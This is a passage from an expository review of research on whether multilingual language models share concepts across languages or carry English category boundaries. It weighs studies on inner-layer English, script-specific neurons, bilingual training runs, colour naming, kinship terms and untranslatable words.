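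Zhong and colleagues also asked, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. The answer is April, but the middle layers first leaned towards answers that fit the culture of the model's favoured inner language, and the correct answer emerged only in later layers. This suggests that the inner language can affect some of the content, not only the words used to express it. But the team tried only a few such questions, and getting the month wrong is not the same as having a different concept of a school year.

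The evidence on models from Chinese developers is mixed. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the middle layers of Qwen 1.5, though it did find English in the French model Mistral 7B. Qian and Scherrer, however, found an early switch to English in the much newer Qwen3.5. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports many Chinese tokens in the inner layers of Qwen-3 as the model began to reason about a problem, followed by a shift to English. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, the paper counted tokens only as English or non-English.

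In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5 as they solved maths problems in 11 languages. The correct answer became more likely from layer to layer in much the same way in every language, and the pattern was close to that for English, especially in languages with plenty of training data. Liu and colleagues call this an English-centred path, but the same similarity would appear if all the languages, including English, followed one neutral path. Because the answers were numbers, it is even harder to tell what language the path was in.

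Models can also form representations shared across languages without relying on English. In the word-order study, the balanced model mGPT showed no English in its inner layers, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations even in models retrained without a dominant language.

### Script and language

Some apparent differences between languages are differences in script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons and features that activate mainly for one language, then gave the models the same sentences in Latin letters. Hindi in its usual script and Hindi in Latin letters activated almost entirely different sets of these units. Across languages, the overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, where 1 means identical. Hindi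 in Latin letters also had close to zero overlap with English, so the change of script did not make the model process Hindi as English.

Scrambling the order of the words mattered much less. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the units for normal and scrambled text was often above 0.7. A unit that researchers call a "Hindi neuron" may therefore respond to Hindi letters or common sequences of letters, and have little to do with Hindi grammar. The units were still separated by script in larger models that handled the Latin-letter versions better.

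Verma and colleagues conclude that models don't merge languages into a single inner language. But their method can't show that concepts are separate, because it selects units that favour one language and leaves out those that respond equally to all of them. They also found that the units that stayed the same when the surface of the text changed mattered most when a model was writing. A model could use different units to recognise Hindi in two scripts and still arrive at the same concept of a book.

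### Three readings of the evidence

Few of the experiments support a literal version of the first reading, in which the model turns a prompt into English words, works with those and translates the result. The English words in the middle layers can follow French word order, small grammatical words often don't appear in English, and some models favour Japanese instead.

On the second reading, the model uses neutral concepts, and the lens gives English words for them because the rows for English words are nearest to them. Anthropic's features, the averages across languages, and the finding that two lenses can give words in different languages for the same content all fit this reading well.

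The third reading is that the concepts are shared but have English boundaries. When processing Mandarin, such a model would treat *bófù* (a father's elder brother) and *jiùfù* (a mother's brother) as cases of a single broad "uncle", and would need other information to choose which word to write. It could do this without translating either word into English. This reading matters most for the question of universal concepts, because a model could share all its concepts between languages and still have learned them from one culture.

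These experiments can't distinguish the second reading from the third because of the words tested. Wendler and colleagues chose single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, with single-token English translations. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts and took their translations from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that grew out of the English WordNet. For the definitions, they started from a list of 200 English words for things people can draw. The word-order study began with 200 concrete English nouns, and Anthropic used "small" and "hot". English and Chinese speakers use their words for "flower" and "book" for nearly the same things, so these concepts would have nearly the same boundaries whichever language they followed.

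The sum that Dumas and colleagues tested shows the problem. A more general version has a third part:

representation of a word = concept + language + adjustment

The adjustment covers any difference between a concept's boundaries in a particular language and its boundaries in the shared version. Choosing words that translate easily, such as "book", should leave almost nothing to adjust, whatever the model has learned, so averaging over five languages will work. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

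A better test would use words for which the two readings predict different results:

| Test | If concepts are neutral | If concepts have English boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the lens while the model is writing *huā* | "flower" can come first | "flower" can come first |
| Average "book" over five languages | The model can translate it | The model can translate it |
| Copy the middle-layer representation of *jiùfù* over "uncle" in an English prompt, then ask which side of the family he is on | The mother's side | A guess |

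If the model could only guess, that would be good evidence that its concepts follow English boundaries, provided that it answers correctly when it reads the Mandarin word normally. A correct answer would be harder to interpret. The model might have a separate concept for a mother's brother, or it might have a broad "uncle" concept and store "mother's side" next to it. Researchers could try to distinguish these possibilities by weakening the copied representation until the model makes mistakes. If it has a broad "uncle" concept, it should confuse *jiùfù* with *bófù* more often than with equally close relatives for whom English has a different word.

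## Training experiments that vary the languages a model learns

If that test showed that a model confuses *jiùfù* with *bófù*, the cause might be the large amount of English in its training text, the small amount of Mandarin, the way the model splits Mandarin into tokens, or random variation between training runs. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question, because they usually differ in much more than their languages. For example, Aya 23 showed less English in its inner layers than Llama 3.1, but the two models also differed in size and developer.

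Researchers who train their own models can change only the languages while keeping the design, the tokens and the amount of text the same. They can also train the same model several times from different random starting points to measure how much runs differ when the languages are the same. Because training is expensive, these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

### From 90% English to none

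The experiment in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The researchers trained four 12-layer models on web text and four 4-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They also trained one 12-layer model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

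The team translated TinyStories into all five languages, which makes the experiment a weaker test of whether concepts are universal. If an English story mentions an uncle without giving his side of the family, the Chinese translation has to choose arbitrarily between *jiùfù* (mother's brother) and *shūfù* (father's younger brother). A model trained on such translations learns Chinese words for categories that an English writer chose. The 12-layer models are much better evidence, although some of the web pages they were trained on are also translations.

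The team broke each model's processing down into features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features can affect every later layer. For each feature, it took the 100 passages that activated the feature most and worked out the share *p* in each language. The feature's score is the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ p × log p

| Languages of the 100 passages | Score in bits |
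|---|---|
| All English | 0 |
| 80 English, 5 in each other language | 1.12 |
| 20 in each language | 2.32 |

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end. The pattern was the same for every mixture, including the one without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Features shared between languages therefore do not depend on English.

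The 4-layer models had no peak. The team attributes this to the models' depth, but these models also learned from different text, so the translated stories could have contributed.

As with the shared features in finished models, a high score doesn't show where a feature's boundaries lie. A broad "uncle" feature and a narrow "mother's brother" feature could both get the maximum score. The model trained without English can't have learned its concepts' boundaries from English, but those boundaries could still suit French and German better than Chinese.

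Some signs suggest that the mixture affected more than the score. When the team asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English lacked a group of features for men and women that most of the other languages used. Adding the group by hand produced the right answer, and the group appeared on its own in the models trained on 50% English or less. In the model trained on 20% English, Arabic features linked *qalb*, "heart", with change or transformation. The paper treats this link as recovered etymology. A simpler explanation is that the Arabic words have the same consonants, but in either case English text gives no reason to make the link.

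The paper also reports that features specific to the other languages overlap more with English-specific ones as the share of English grows, with the overlap rising from 77% to 84%. These figures are hard to interpret because a feature counts as specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to both French and English only if its passages were split exactly evenly between them. That definition would give an overlap near zero, so the figures must come from some other calculation.

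### Forty models and eight second languages

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 models with the same design and 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and the others learned English and one other language (Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German).

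The text came from *BabyBabelLM*, a collection by Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) that approximates what children hear and read, including speech to children, schoolbooks, stories and film subtitles. The researchers added more subtitles for languages that had too little of this material. Subtitles are often translations of English-language films, so some of the second-language text probably reflected English categories. The mix of sources also varies by language, so two bilingual models could differ because one learned from more schoolbooks.

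Mukherjee and colleagues compared two models by finding the rotation that best lined up the models' representations of 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English concepts, from areas such as food, family, religion and clothing, along 50 contrasts such as white–red, mother–father and individualism–collectivism.

Their illustration is a wedding dress. Brides in China have traditionally worn red, so a model that learns Chinese might place the English phrase "wedding dress" closer to "red". To measure this, one takes the direction that leads from "white" to "red" and finds how far along it "wedding dress" lies:

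position = wedding dress · (red − white) / length of (red − white)

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, as before. Suppose the position is 5.0 in an English-only model and 7.4 in an English–Chinese model, a difference of 2.4. These positions are invented because the paper gives none for this example. Two English-only models with different random starting points differ by 2.26 on average, so only the remaining 0.14 can be attributed to adding Chinese.

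Mukherjee and colleagues averaged such differences over all the concepts and contrasts, then subtracted the average for English-only pairs. A bilingual model may also differ because it was trained on less English, for longer or on different documents, so they made four comparisons. They trained every bilingual model for 1,500 steps in English and 1,500 in its other language, about 49 million tokens each.

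| Comparison | Steps for the English-only model | English documents | Median difference beyond English-only pairs | As a share of the difference between English-only pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of English | 1,500 | Same | 0.16 | 7% |
| Same amount of English | 1,500 | Different | 0.18 | 8% |
| Same total training | 3,000 | Same | 0.53 | 17% |
| Same total training | 3,000 | Different | 0.32 | 10% |

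The difference was above zero for all eight languages in all four comparisons, and on average it was largest in the middle layers, where other researchers found English in existing models. The upper two rows better isolate a second language's influence on English, because in the lower two the bilingual model has seen only half as much English, which could explain the higher figures. No row controls for everything, because the model has to train on something during the extra 1,500 steps.

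### How much the shifts can show

The effect is small compared with ordinary variation between runs. The baseline comes from only three pairs of English-only models at each training length. At 1,500 steps, the standard deviation of their differences was 0.18, about the size of the median effect in the upper two rows. Each bilingual model was trained only once. The 32 positive results out of 32 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparisons share some models. One unusual English-only model would raise the figure for every language compared with it.

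Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that the same concept can move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language, and give twelve examples. But they chose these examples to show reversals, and random variation between runs would also produce some. Several English–Chinese runs that all moved "wedding dress" towards "red" would be better evidence.

The result would have been the same without the rotation fitted on 3,000 words, because rotating a concept and a contrast together leaves the concept's position unchanged, just as rotating the toy network for "uncle" and "aunt" left its sums unchanged. The average over the sixteen comparisons with shared documents was therefore exactly 0.386 whether the team fitted the rotation to the input embeddings or to the inner layers, so trying different rotations doesn't test the result. A more flexible alignment, which can also stretch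 the space, gave a larger difference of 0.580.

The models had also learned very little. They were trained on at most one token for every three parameters, while the models in the five-language experiment were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The differences were present from the first checkpoint, at 500 steps, to the last, at 3,000, but nobody knows whether they would persist with 60 times as much training.

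The team wrote the 50 contrasts by hand, though it chose them all before looking at the results. Some of the test concepts are odd phrases, such as "extended mother" and "sacred curse". The experiment measured only internal representations, so it doesn't show that a bilingual model would write anything different about weddings.

The team also compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, and these changed by only 0.015 beyond the difference between English-only runs. It would be misleading to set this directly against the 0.386 for positions. Disagreement about neighbours runs from 0 to 1, whereas positions have no upper limit and grow with the length of the lists. Dividing each figure by its own baseline makes them easier to compare:

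| Measure | Difference between English-only runs | Extra difference with a second language | Extra as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the inner layers | 2.73 | 0.386 | 14% |
| Positions in the input embeddings | 0.13 | 0.014 | 11% |
| Nearest neighbours in the inner layers | 0.772 | 0.015 | 2% |

Neighbour lists still changed less than positions, but the gap was about sevenfold instead of 26-fold. The neighbour score also has little room to rise, because two English-only runs already differ on most neighbours. For other list lengths, from 5 to 100 neighbours, the extra difference was between 0.013 and 0.025.

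The same correction weakens one of the paper's main claims, that the second language affects the inner layers much more than the input embeddings. Most of the gap between 0.386 and 0.014 exists because the inner layers use larger numbers. The peak in the middle layers is better supported, because it remained when the team gave all the lists the same length.

If every concept moves the same distance towards "red", every position on that contrast changes but every neighbour list stays the same. However, the peak in the middle layers remained when the team standardised positions against neutral words, so a uniform movement probably isn't the whole explanation.

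### Foreign categories or competition for capacity

A second language could shift English concepts because its speakers group things differently or write about different things. It could also shift them by using some of a small network's capacity. Mukherjee and colleagues say their controls do not identify the mechanism.

The researchers also tested 100 common physical terms, including body parts, to see whether the effect was limited to culture. Positions of the physical terms shifted by 0.483, compared with 0.386 for the main concepts, and their neighbours changed by 0.165, compared with 0.015. The two neighbour figures may not be comparable, since 25 neighbours would be a quarter of the physical list but a fortieth of the main one. The paper concludes that the second language changes representations in general, not just cultural ones.

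This result counts against explanations that depend on customs, such as the colour of wedding dresses. Foreign categories remain a possible explanation, because languages also divide up the body differently. Ukrainian *ruka* covers the hand and the arm, and Indonesian *kaki* covers the foot and the leg. The physical terms would be a good control only if their boundaries were the same in all nine languages.

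A better control is a second language with no foreign categories at all. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, made one by copying English and giving every token a new symbol. The copy has the same grammar and meanings as English, but a model has no way of knowing in advance that the two are related. They measured how well small models predicted English using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better:

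| Training text | Perplexity on English |
|---|---|
| 600 million tokens of English | 25.3 |
| The same amount of English, plus as much copied English | 26.1 |
| The same amount of English, plus as much French, with separate tokens | 26.4 |
| The same amount of English, plus as much French, with shared tokens where spellings match | 26.0 |

The copy made the model worse at English by about as much as French did, so a second language can interfere with English without adding any new categories. This experiment measured perplexity rather than the positions of concepts, but the same interference could have moved the concepts in Mukherjee and colleagues' models, which were also trained on equal amounts of two languages. They did not train a model on English and a copy of English. If such a model's concepts shifted as much as those of the English–Chinese model, foreign categories would not be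 needed to explain the result.

Another approach tests whether it matters which second language a model learns. Issam, Winther and Frank (2026), in *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, trained 55 small models, most of them on English and one other language. They used the models' predictions to estimate how long readers from 12 first-language backgrounds would look at each word of an English text. A model that had learned the reader's first language usually did better than one that had learned a different language. For the time readers spent on a word before first looking away, the matching model added significant information to the other model in 55% of comparisons, and the other model added significant information to the matching one in 30%. The matching model had no such advantage for the first fixation on a word.

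Competition for space can't easily explain this, because it should interfere with English in much the same way whichever language is second. The experiment also tested predictions, which Mukherjee and colleagues didn't do. But the reader's language could have affected the predictions through grammar or spelling, and the size of the advantage depended on how much its script overlapped with the English script. The result shows that specific languages affect a model's English, but it doesn't show that these effects involve categories.

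Kinship terms would allow a more direct test with Mukherjee and colleagues' eight languages. Chinese, Persian and Bulgarian have separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, while French, Dutch and German use one word for both. If foreign categories change a model's English, the English phrases "my mother's brother" and "my father's brother" should be further apart in models that learned Chinese, Persian or Bulgarian than in models that learned French, Dutch or German. If the shifts come only from competition, the two groups should not differ. Each language would need several training runs, and the copy of English would provide a baseline for how far the phrases drift apart without foreign categories.

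### A shared space that depends on its languages

The two training experiments measured different things, so their results need not conflict. One used an entropy score to measure whether the languages inside one model use the same features, and found a shared space whatever the mixture of training languages. The other found that the mixture changes the representations, based on whether two models position the same English concepts in the same way.

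Suppose an English–Dutch model places "wedding dress" at 5.0 on the white–red contrast, whether the prompt is in English or Dutch, and an English–Chinese model places it at 7.4 in both of its languages. In each model, a feature for wedding dresses could activate equally for both languages and get the highest possible score, even though the two models differ in how red they rate a wedding dress.

Sharing concepts between languages may even cause the shift. If a model uses one concept of a wedding for both English and Chinese, text in either language can change it. Learning about Chinese weddings would be unlikely to change the English concept if the model stored the two languages entirely separately.

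Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found a similar combination inside a single model. They examined 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using Dumas and colleagues' method of averaging the representation of a word such as "book" over several languages. Early in training, an average that excluded English could already make the model write the word in a language that had not contributed to the average. For Chinese and Russian output, these averages worked at least as well as representations from English alone, so the shared space was not simply an English one that other languages joined later.

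However, the languages were not equally well connected to it. Compared with ordinary translation, the averages helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, which is also the order of their shares of the training text. A matched experiment would give stronger evidence about the effect of the mixture, because these languages differ in more than their share.

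Averaging also changed some meanings. Spanish *mañana* means both "morning" and "tomorrow". In ordinary translation the model wrote "morning", but with the average it wrote "tomorrow". French *avocat* changed in the same way from "avocado" to "attorney". Körner and colleagues explain that the average loses ambiguities found in only some of the languages and keeps the dominant sense that the languages share. Averaging a different set of languages could therefore favour a different sense.

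Some of what languages share inside a multilingual model would probably arise even if each language were learned separately. *The Same but Different* (2025) reports that an English model and a Chinese model, trained independently, use the same circuit for the same grammatical process. It also reports that processes found in only some languages are handled by separate components. If concepts work the same way, the concept of "book" would be much the same in every model, and the choice of training languages would matter most for words like "uncle".

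Nobody has yet measured sharing and shifts in the same set of models, and the amount of sharing may depend on how evenly the training text is split between languages. In Schäfer and colleagues' models, the embeddings of English words and their exact copies had an average similarity of only 0.02 when the two languages were equally common, and 0.28 when one made up 90% of the text. Imbalance did not have the same effect in their experiments with English and French. The result with copied English suggests that the models Mukherjee and colleagues trained on equal amounts of two languages might have shared few concepts across those languages. If the shifts were just as large in models that shared almost nothing, competition would be the more likely cause.

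## Behavioural tests on colours, kinship and words without a translation

If a model confuses *jiùfù* with *bófù*, the confusion should also appear in what it writes, so researchers can look for it without examining the model's internals or training a new one. A model whose categories follow English should make mistakes where another language makes a distinction that English lacks. Hindi, for example, calls a father's elder brother *tau* and his younger brother *chacha*. A model with a single broad concept of "uncle" might mix these up, but it should rarely confuse either with the word for a grandmother.

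Behaviour is only indirect evidence about concepts, though. A model with a single broad concept of "uncle" can still write *tau* if it stores "elder" separately, and a model with two separate concepts might wrongly write *chacha* because it has seen *tau* too rarely. So a correct term doesn't show which concepts the model has, and a mistake is evidence that it follows English categories only if scarce data would not have caused the same mistake.

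### Colour names

Many models misname colours even in English. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name the 330 chips of the World Color Survey, choosing from a fixed list of English terms. The models received each colour as red, green and blue values or, if they accept images, as a coloured square. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B named the chips almost as English speakers do, but many others used simpler colour-naming systems than English.

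Two models, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, divided the colours more like speakers of some of the survey's small languages than like English speakers. They are unlikely to have learned this from text in those languages, because so little exists. A more likely explanation is that human languages with few colour terms lie near the efficient trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, so a model with a simple and fairly efficient system will resemble one of them. Olmo's match with English improved only slightly during its initial training on text, and most during the much shorter training to follow instructions that came afterwards. Some of its mismatches with English may therefore reflect difficulty with the task rather than different colour categories.

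Imel and Zaslavsky then tested whether models favour efficient categories in general or had only learned English ones. They gave four large models a few colours with made-up names, which were random at first. Each model named all 330 colours, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, like a language passing from one generation to the next. The categories were close to the optimal trade-off within about four rounds, and they gradually came to resemble those of real languages. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the whole human range, from simple systems to complex ones, while the other three settled on simple ones.

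The prompts mentioned "features" and never colours, but a model that has read many web pages might recognise three such numbers as a colour code. Gemini's results with circles make this more plausible. It struggled when pairs of numbers described each circle's size and the angle of its line, but formed compact categories when it saw pictures of the circles. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that no text online links such numbers to anything visible. The efficient colour categories could therefore still depend on what people have written about colour.

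*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) gives better evidence that models can use colour boundaries that English lacks. It compared GPT-4's names for colour codes with those of 103 English and 51 Russian speakers, all chosen from a list of 15 names. In Russian, GPT-4 used separate names for lighter and darker blues, as Russian speakers do. But the list supplied both names, so a model with one broad "blue" category could have split it by lightness, as the English speakers in Winawer and colleagues' experiment did when asked.

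Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested models that accept images in ten languages, without giving them a list of names. They showed 957 plain patches to six models (the paper sometimes counts five) and collected 100 answers for each patch. They then counted the colour terms that all the models used in a given language:

| Language | Terms that all the models used |
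|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the differences to unequal training data, which is plausible, but these counts are a poor measure of a model's vocabulary. The French list lacks *vert* ("green"), although green was the colour that French answers mentioned most often, and the German list lacks *grün*. A word drops off the list if a single model never uses it or answers in an unusual form. The counts also don't show where a model switches from one colour name to the next, which a test of boundaries needs to measure.

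The English results are more informative about the boundaries between colour categories. On the 111 chips whose names people agree on most, the AI models gave the expected name 83% to 100% of the time. On all 330 chips, they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming 64% to 83% of the time. This fits the idea that AI models share the centres of human categories more than the edges, though some of the drop may come from comparing their answers with computer models instead of the names people agree on.

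Gomez-Villa and colleagues also compared four versions of the model InternVL that had the same visual component but language components of different sizes. The smallest version used the 21 common English terms in 73% of its answers, the 8-billion-parameter version in 60% and the largest in 79%. The choice of colour names therefore depends on more than the visual component.

A model can also have enough information to sort colours without arranging them as people see them. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared models' representations of colour descriptions with perceptual distances between the colours, measured in CIELAB. For samples of 122 English descriptions, CKA peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the first layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last. Yet a simple classifier using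 layer 6 of Mistral 7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. Part of the mismatch comes from imprecise descriptions such as "shark skin". Descriptions containing a basic term such as "red" matched human perception three to four times as well as the others.

Descriptions of the same colours in different languages agreed more, with an average CKA of 0.56 to 0.71 in the input embeddings and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models share a geometry of colour language more than a geometry of colour perception. But this is weak evidence of shared colour concepts, because the agreement was highest in the input embeddings, before any processing, where shared pieces of words could produce it.

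### Kinship terms

*Recognized but Not Produced* tests 25 family relationships in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts, written in English, asked for a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation in one of these languages, addressed to a relative such as "my father's elder brother". Each model answered every prompt three times, and an answer was correct if it contained an accepted term in the right script. Two of the models also chose the right term from four options:

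| Model | Wrote the right term | Chose the right term |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.29% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.70% | Not tested |
| Sarvam-M | 40.48% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.06% | 90.67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.24% | 77.92% |

Two of GPT-OSS-120B's choices were blank. On the 75 items that remain, it wrote the right term 36.00% of the time.

According to the paper, the multiple-choice results don't establish that the two models know the terms and merely fail to use them. Choosing an option requires no spelling and no Korean or Indian script, whereas Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Latin letters, so every one counted as wrong. The wrong options were also a broad mix of kinship terms, not deliberately close relatives. A model with a single broad concept of "uncle" could pick *tau* correctly if the other options were words for a grandmother, a niece and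 a sister-in-law.

The wrong answers give some support to the idea that the model's concepts follow English boundaries. GPT-OSS-120B used the Hindi word for a father's mother, *dadiji*, for a mother's mother, and the word for a brother's daughter, *bhatiji*, for a sister's daughter. English has one word for each pair. Across five such pairs in Hindi, the model scored 90 percentage points higher on the father's side than on the mother's. A model would produce this pattern if its concept of "grandmother" covered both sides and it always chose the more common Hindi word.

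Scarce data could also produce it, if Hindi text mentions relatives on the father's side more often. In Korean, the five models averaged only 4 points better on the father's side, and they did 43 points better on a mother's sister than on a father's sister. English uses "aunt" for both, so its categories can't explain why the models did better on the mother's sister. One possible reason is that Koreans also use *imo*, "mother's sister", for women outside the family, which makes it a common word. Some of these differences are noise. Tamil showed a 9-point advantage for the father's side, although four of its five pairs use the same word for both sides.

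The results for in-laws also suggest that scarce data is the problem. English uses "sister-in-law" for both an elder brother's wife and a husband's sister, but the models got the first right 58% of the time and the second only 19%. If English categories were the main problem, the two should have been about equally hard.

Not every failure is a confusion between relatives. Of the 1,290 failed messages, 52% contained another kinship term from the benchmark's list, but so did 31% of the correct messages, since a greeting can mention several relatives. Some of the failed messages may be acceptable. GPT-OSS-120B wrote *halmeoni*, "grandmother", where the benchmark required *oe-halmeoni*, "maternal grandmother", but Koreans often address a maternal grandmother simply as *halmeoni*.

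The two best models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, come from Chinese companies, and Chinese has separate words for many relatives that share one word in English. Training on more Chinese might have given these models finer kinship concepts, which they could then use in Hindi. But they are also much newer than Llama-3.3-70B, so the comparison can't establish this. A better test would use pairs of equally common Hindi terms, where English has two words for some pairs and one for others. If models mainly confused the pairs that share an English word, scarce data would no longer be a good explanation.

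### Words without a translation

Researchers can't list every emotion in advance as they can with relatives, so *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) looks for lexical gaps, where a word in one language has no translation in the other, in the representations of models trained only on Korean and English. Jung and colleagues put each emotion adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and measured how similar its representation was to that of the nearest word in the other language. Words without a translation should be less similar to their nearest neighbour than words with one.

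The test compared 209 Korean words that have an English translation with 19 that don't, and 235 English words that have a Korean translation with 27 that don't. It was repeated in each direction on 4,000 versions of the representations, which varied in the model, the layer, the processing and the words used for fitting. Words without a translation had weaker matches in 94% of the versions from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean.

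A classifier based on these similarities had an AUC of 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen gap word as more likely to be a gap than a randomly chosen ordinary word, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but with AUCs this low it probably also flags many ordinary words. It is most useful for narrowing the list of words that bilingual speakers have to check.

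Korean emotion words with no English equivalent matched their closest English words more weakly than other Korean words did. This suggests that the models keep some distinctions specific to Korean rather than forcing every Korean emotion into an English category, as one would expect from models that learned a lot of Korean. Rarity could also weaken the matches, because a model may represent a word poorly if it has seldom seen it. Jung and colleagues also cite a finding that models trained mainly on English respond poorly to situations involving these words. That would be expected if the models divided emotions the way English does, but such models have also read less Korean.

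Khishigsuren and colleagues found that translation systems distorted sentences more when the target language had no equivalent for a kinship term. These errors are weaker evidence about the systems' concepts than they seem, because anyone translating "my brother" into Korean, even with a perfect grasp of Korean concepts, would have to guess whether he is older or younger than the speaker.

### The language of the prompt and of the reasoning

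Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answers. Related work cited in *Recognized but Not Produced* compared models' answers with surveys from Egypt and the United States, and found that the answers matched a country's survey more closely when the prompt was in that country's main language. This could be because the prompt's language affects what the model recalls. Arabic text contains more opinions by Egyptians than English text does, so an Arabic prompt makes those opinions more likely, even if the model's concepts of family or religion stay the same. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) found that the language of the instructions changed the length and wording of the output, but these changes don't require different concepts either.

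In categorisation tasks, psychologists have reported that Chinese participants tend to group things by relationship (a monkey with a banana), while Americans tend to group them by kind (a monkey with a panda). *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested models from China and the United States with prompts in Chinese and English. The prompt language did not shift the models' categorisation as this research predicts, and it had the opposite of the predicted effect on how they interpreted scenes. The paper suggests that the relations between concepts stay stable across input languages.

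Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, found that language affects how models reason, seemingly through habits of word order. They wrote 400 chains of cause and effect in matching English and Chinese versions, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading. Chinese usually puts the cause first. Models did worse when the researchers reversed this order, especially in Chinese, apparently because the models took the first event to be the cause. When a model reasoned correctly, its representations were very similar across both languages and both orders. The main tests used a model with only 1.8 billion parameters, though the researchers saw similar habits in larger ones.

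Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They made the models reason in 15 different languages but always answer in English. They asked each open-ended question 15 times and counted how many answers were meaningfully different. With Qwen3-8B, 28.55% of the answers were different when it reasoned in English, compared with an average of 36.00% when it reasoned in the other languages. The average gain ranged from 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points across the four models.

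Languages whose representations were further from English gave larger gains. This might be because they lead a model to different concepts, but models also tend to know such languages less well, and less predictable reasoning would also produce more varied answers. Hebrew raised the score by 8 to 13 points, while Chinese, which these models know very well, raised it by only 0.5 to 3. Answer quality also fell by an average of one or two points out of 100. Xu and Zhang found that mixing several reasoning languages covered more cultural knowledge and values. This is probably a real benefit, but differences in what a model recalls in each language can again explain it.

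A model could produce all of these results with the same concepts in every language. In a stronger test, the model would reason in Russian or English and then judge, without naming any colours, which of two blue patches is more like a third. If its judgements at the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy* changed with the language, the change would be harder to attribute to recall.

### Whose judgements count as human

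*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 40 models represent 1,049 items with human categories such as furniture, birds and fruit. The researchers grouped each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured the overlap on a scale where chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and simple word vectors that predate modern language models did about as well as many of the models. Models therefore seem to learn broad categories easily from which words appear together.

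The models did much worse at finer distinctions within a category. For example, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, which some of the original lists included as a very poor example. For most models, such ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with how similar the model's representation of an item was to its representation of the category. The test only compared representations, so a model might still rank the birds correctly if asked.

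The human standard came from three experiments that American psychologists ran in English in the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. If a model agrees with it, we can't tell whether the model's categories are universal or specific to English. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the most typical fruit in California in 1975 may not be the most typical fruit in Kerala, or in text from the whole web. Such differences probably don't explain correlations this low, since the ratings also cover cases such as the robin and the bat.

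Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people. They measure efficiency differently from the studies that found human colour naming to be close to optimal, so the two results need not conflict. The colour studies used distances in human perception, while Shani and colleagues used distances in the models' representations. The clustering method forms groups by making those same distances small, so human categories were almost bound to score worse.

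People who share a language don't all have the same categories. Xie and Alanwar describe a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that others shared their own. The average of their ratings may not match any one person's concept, so a model that differs from the average could still be as close to it as many people are.

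## WordNet and ImageNet as the concept vocabulary of interpretability

The typicality ratings from the 1970s cover about a thousand items. Researchers who want to name the features inside an image model need a longer list. Many have taken one, directly or indirectly, from WordNet, a database of English words that a team at Princeton began building in the 1980s.

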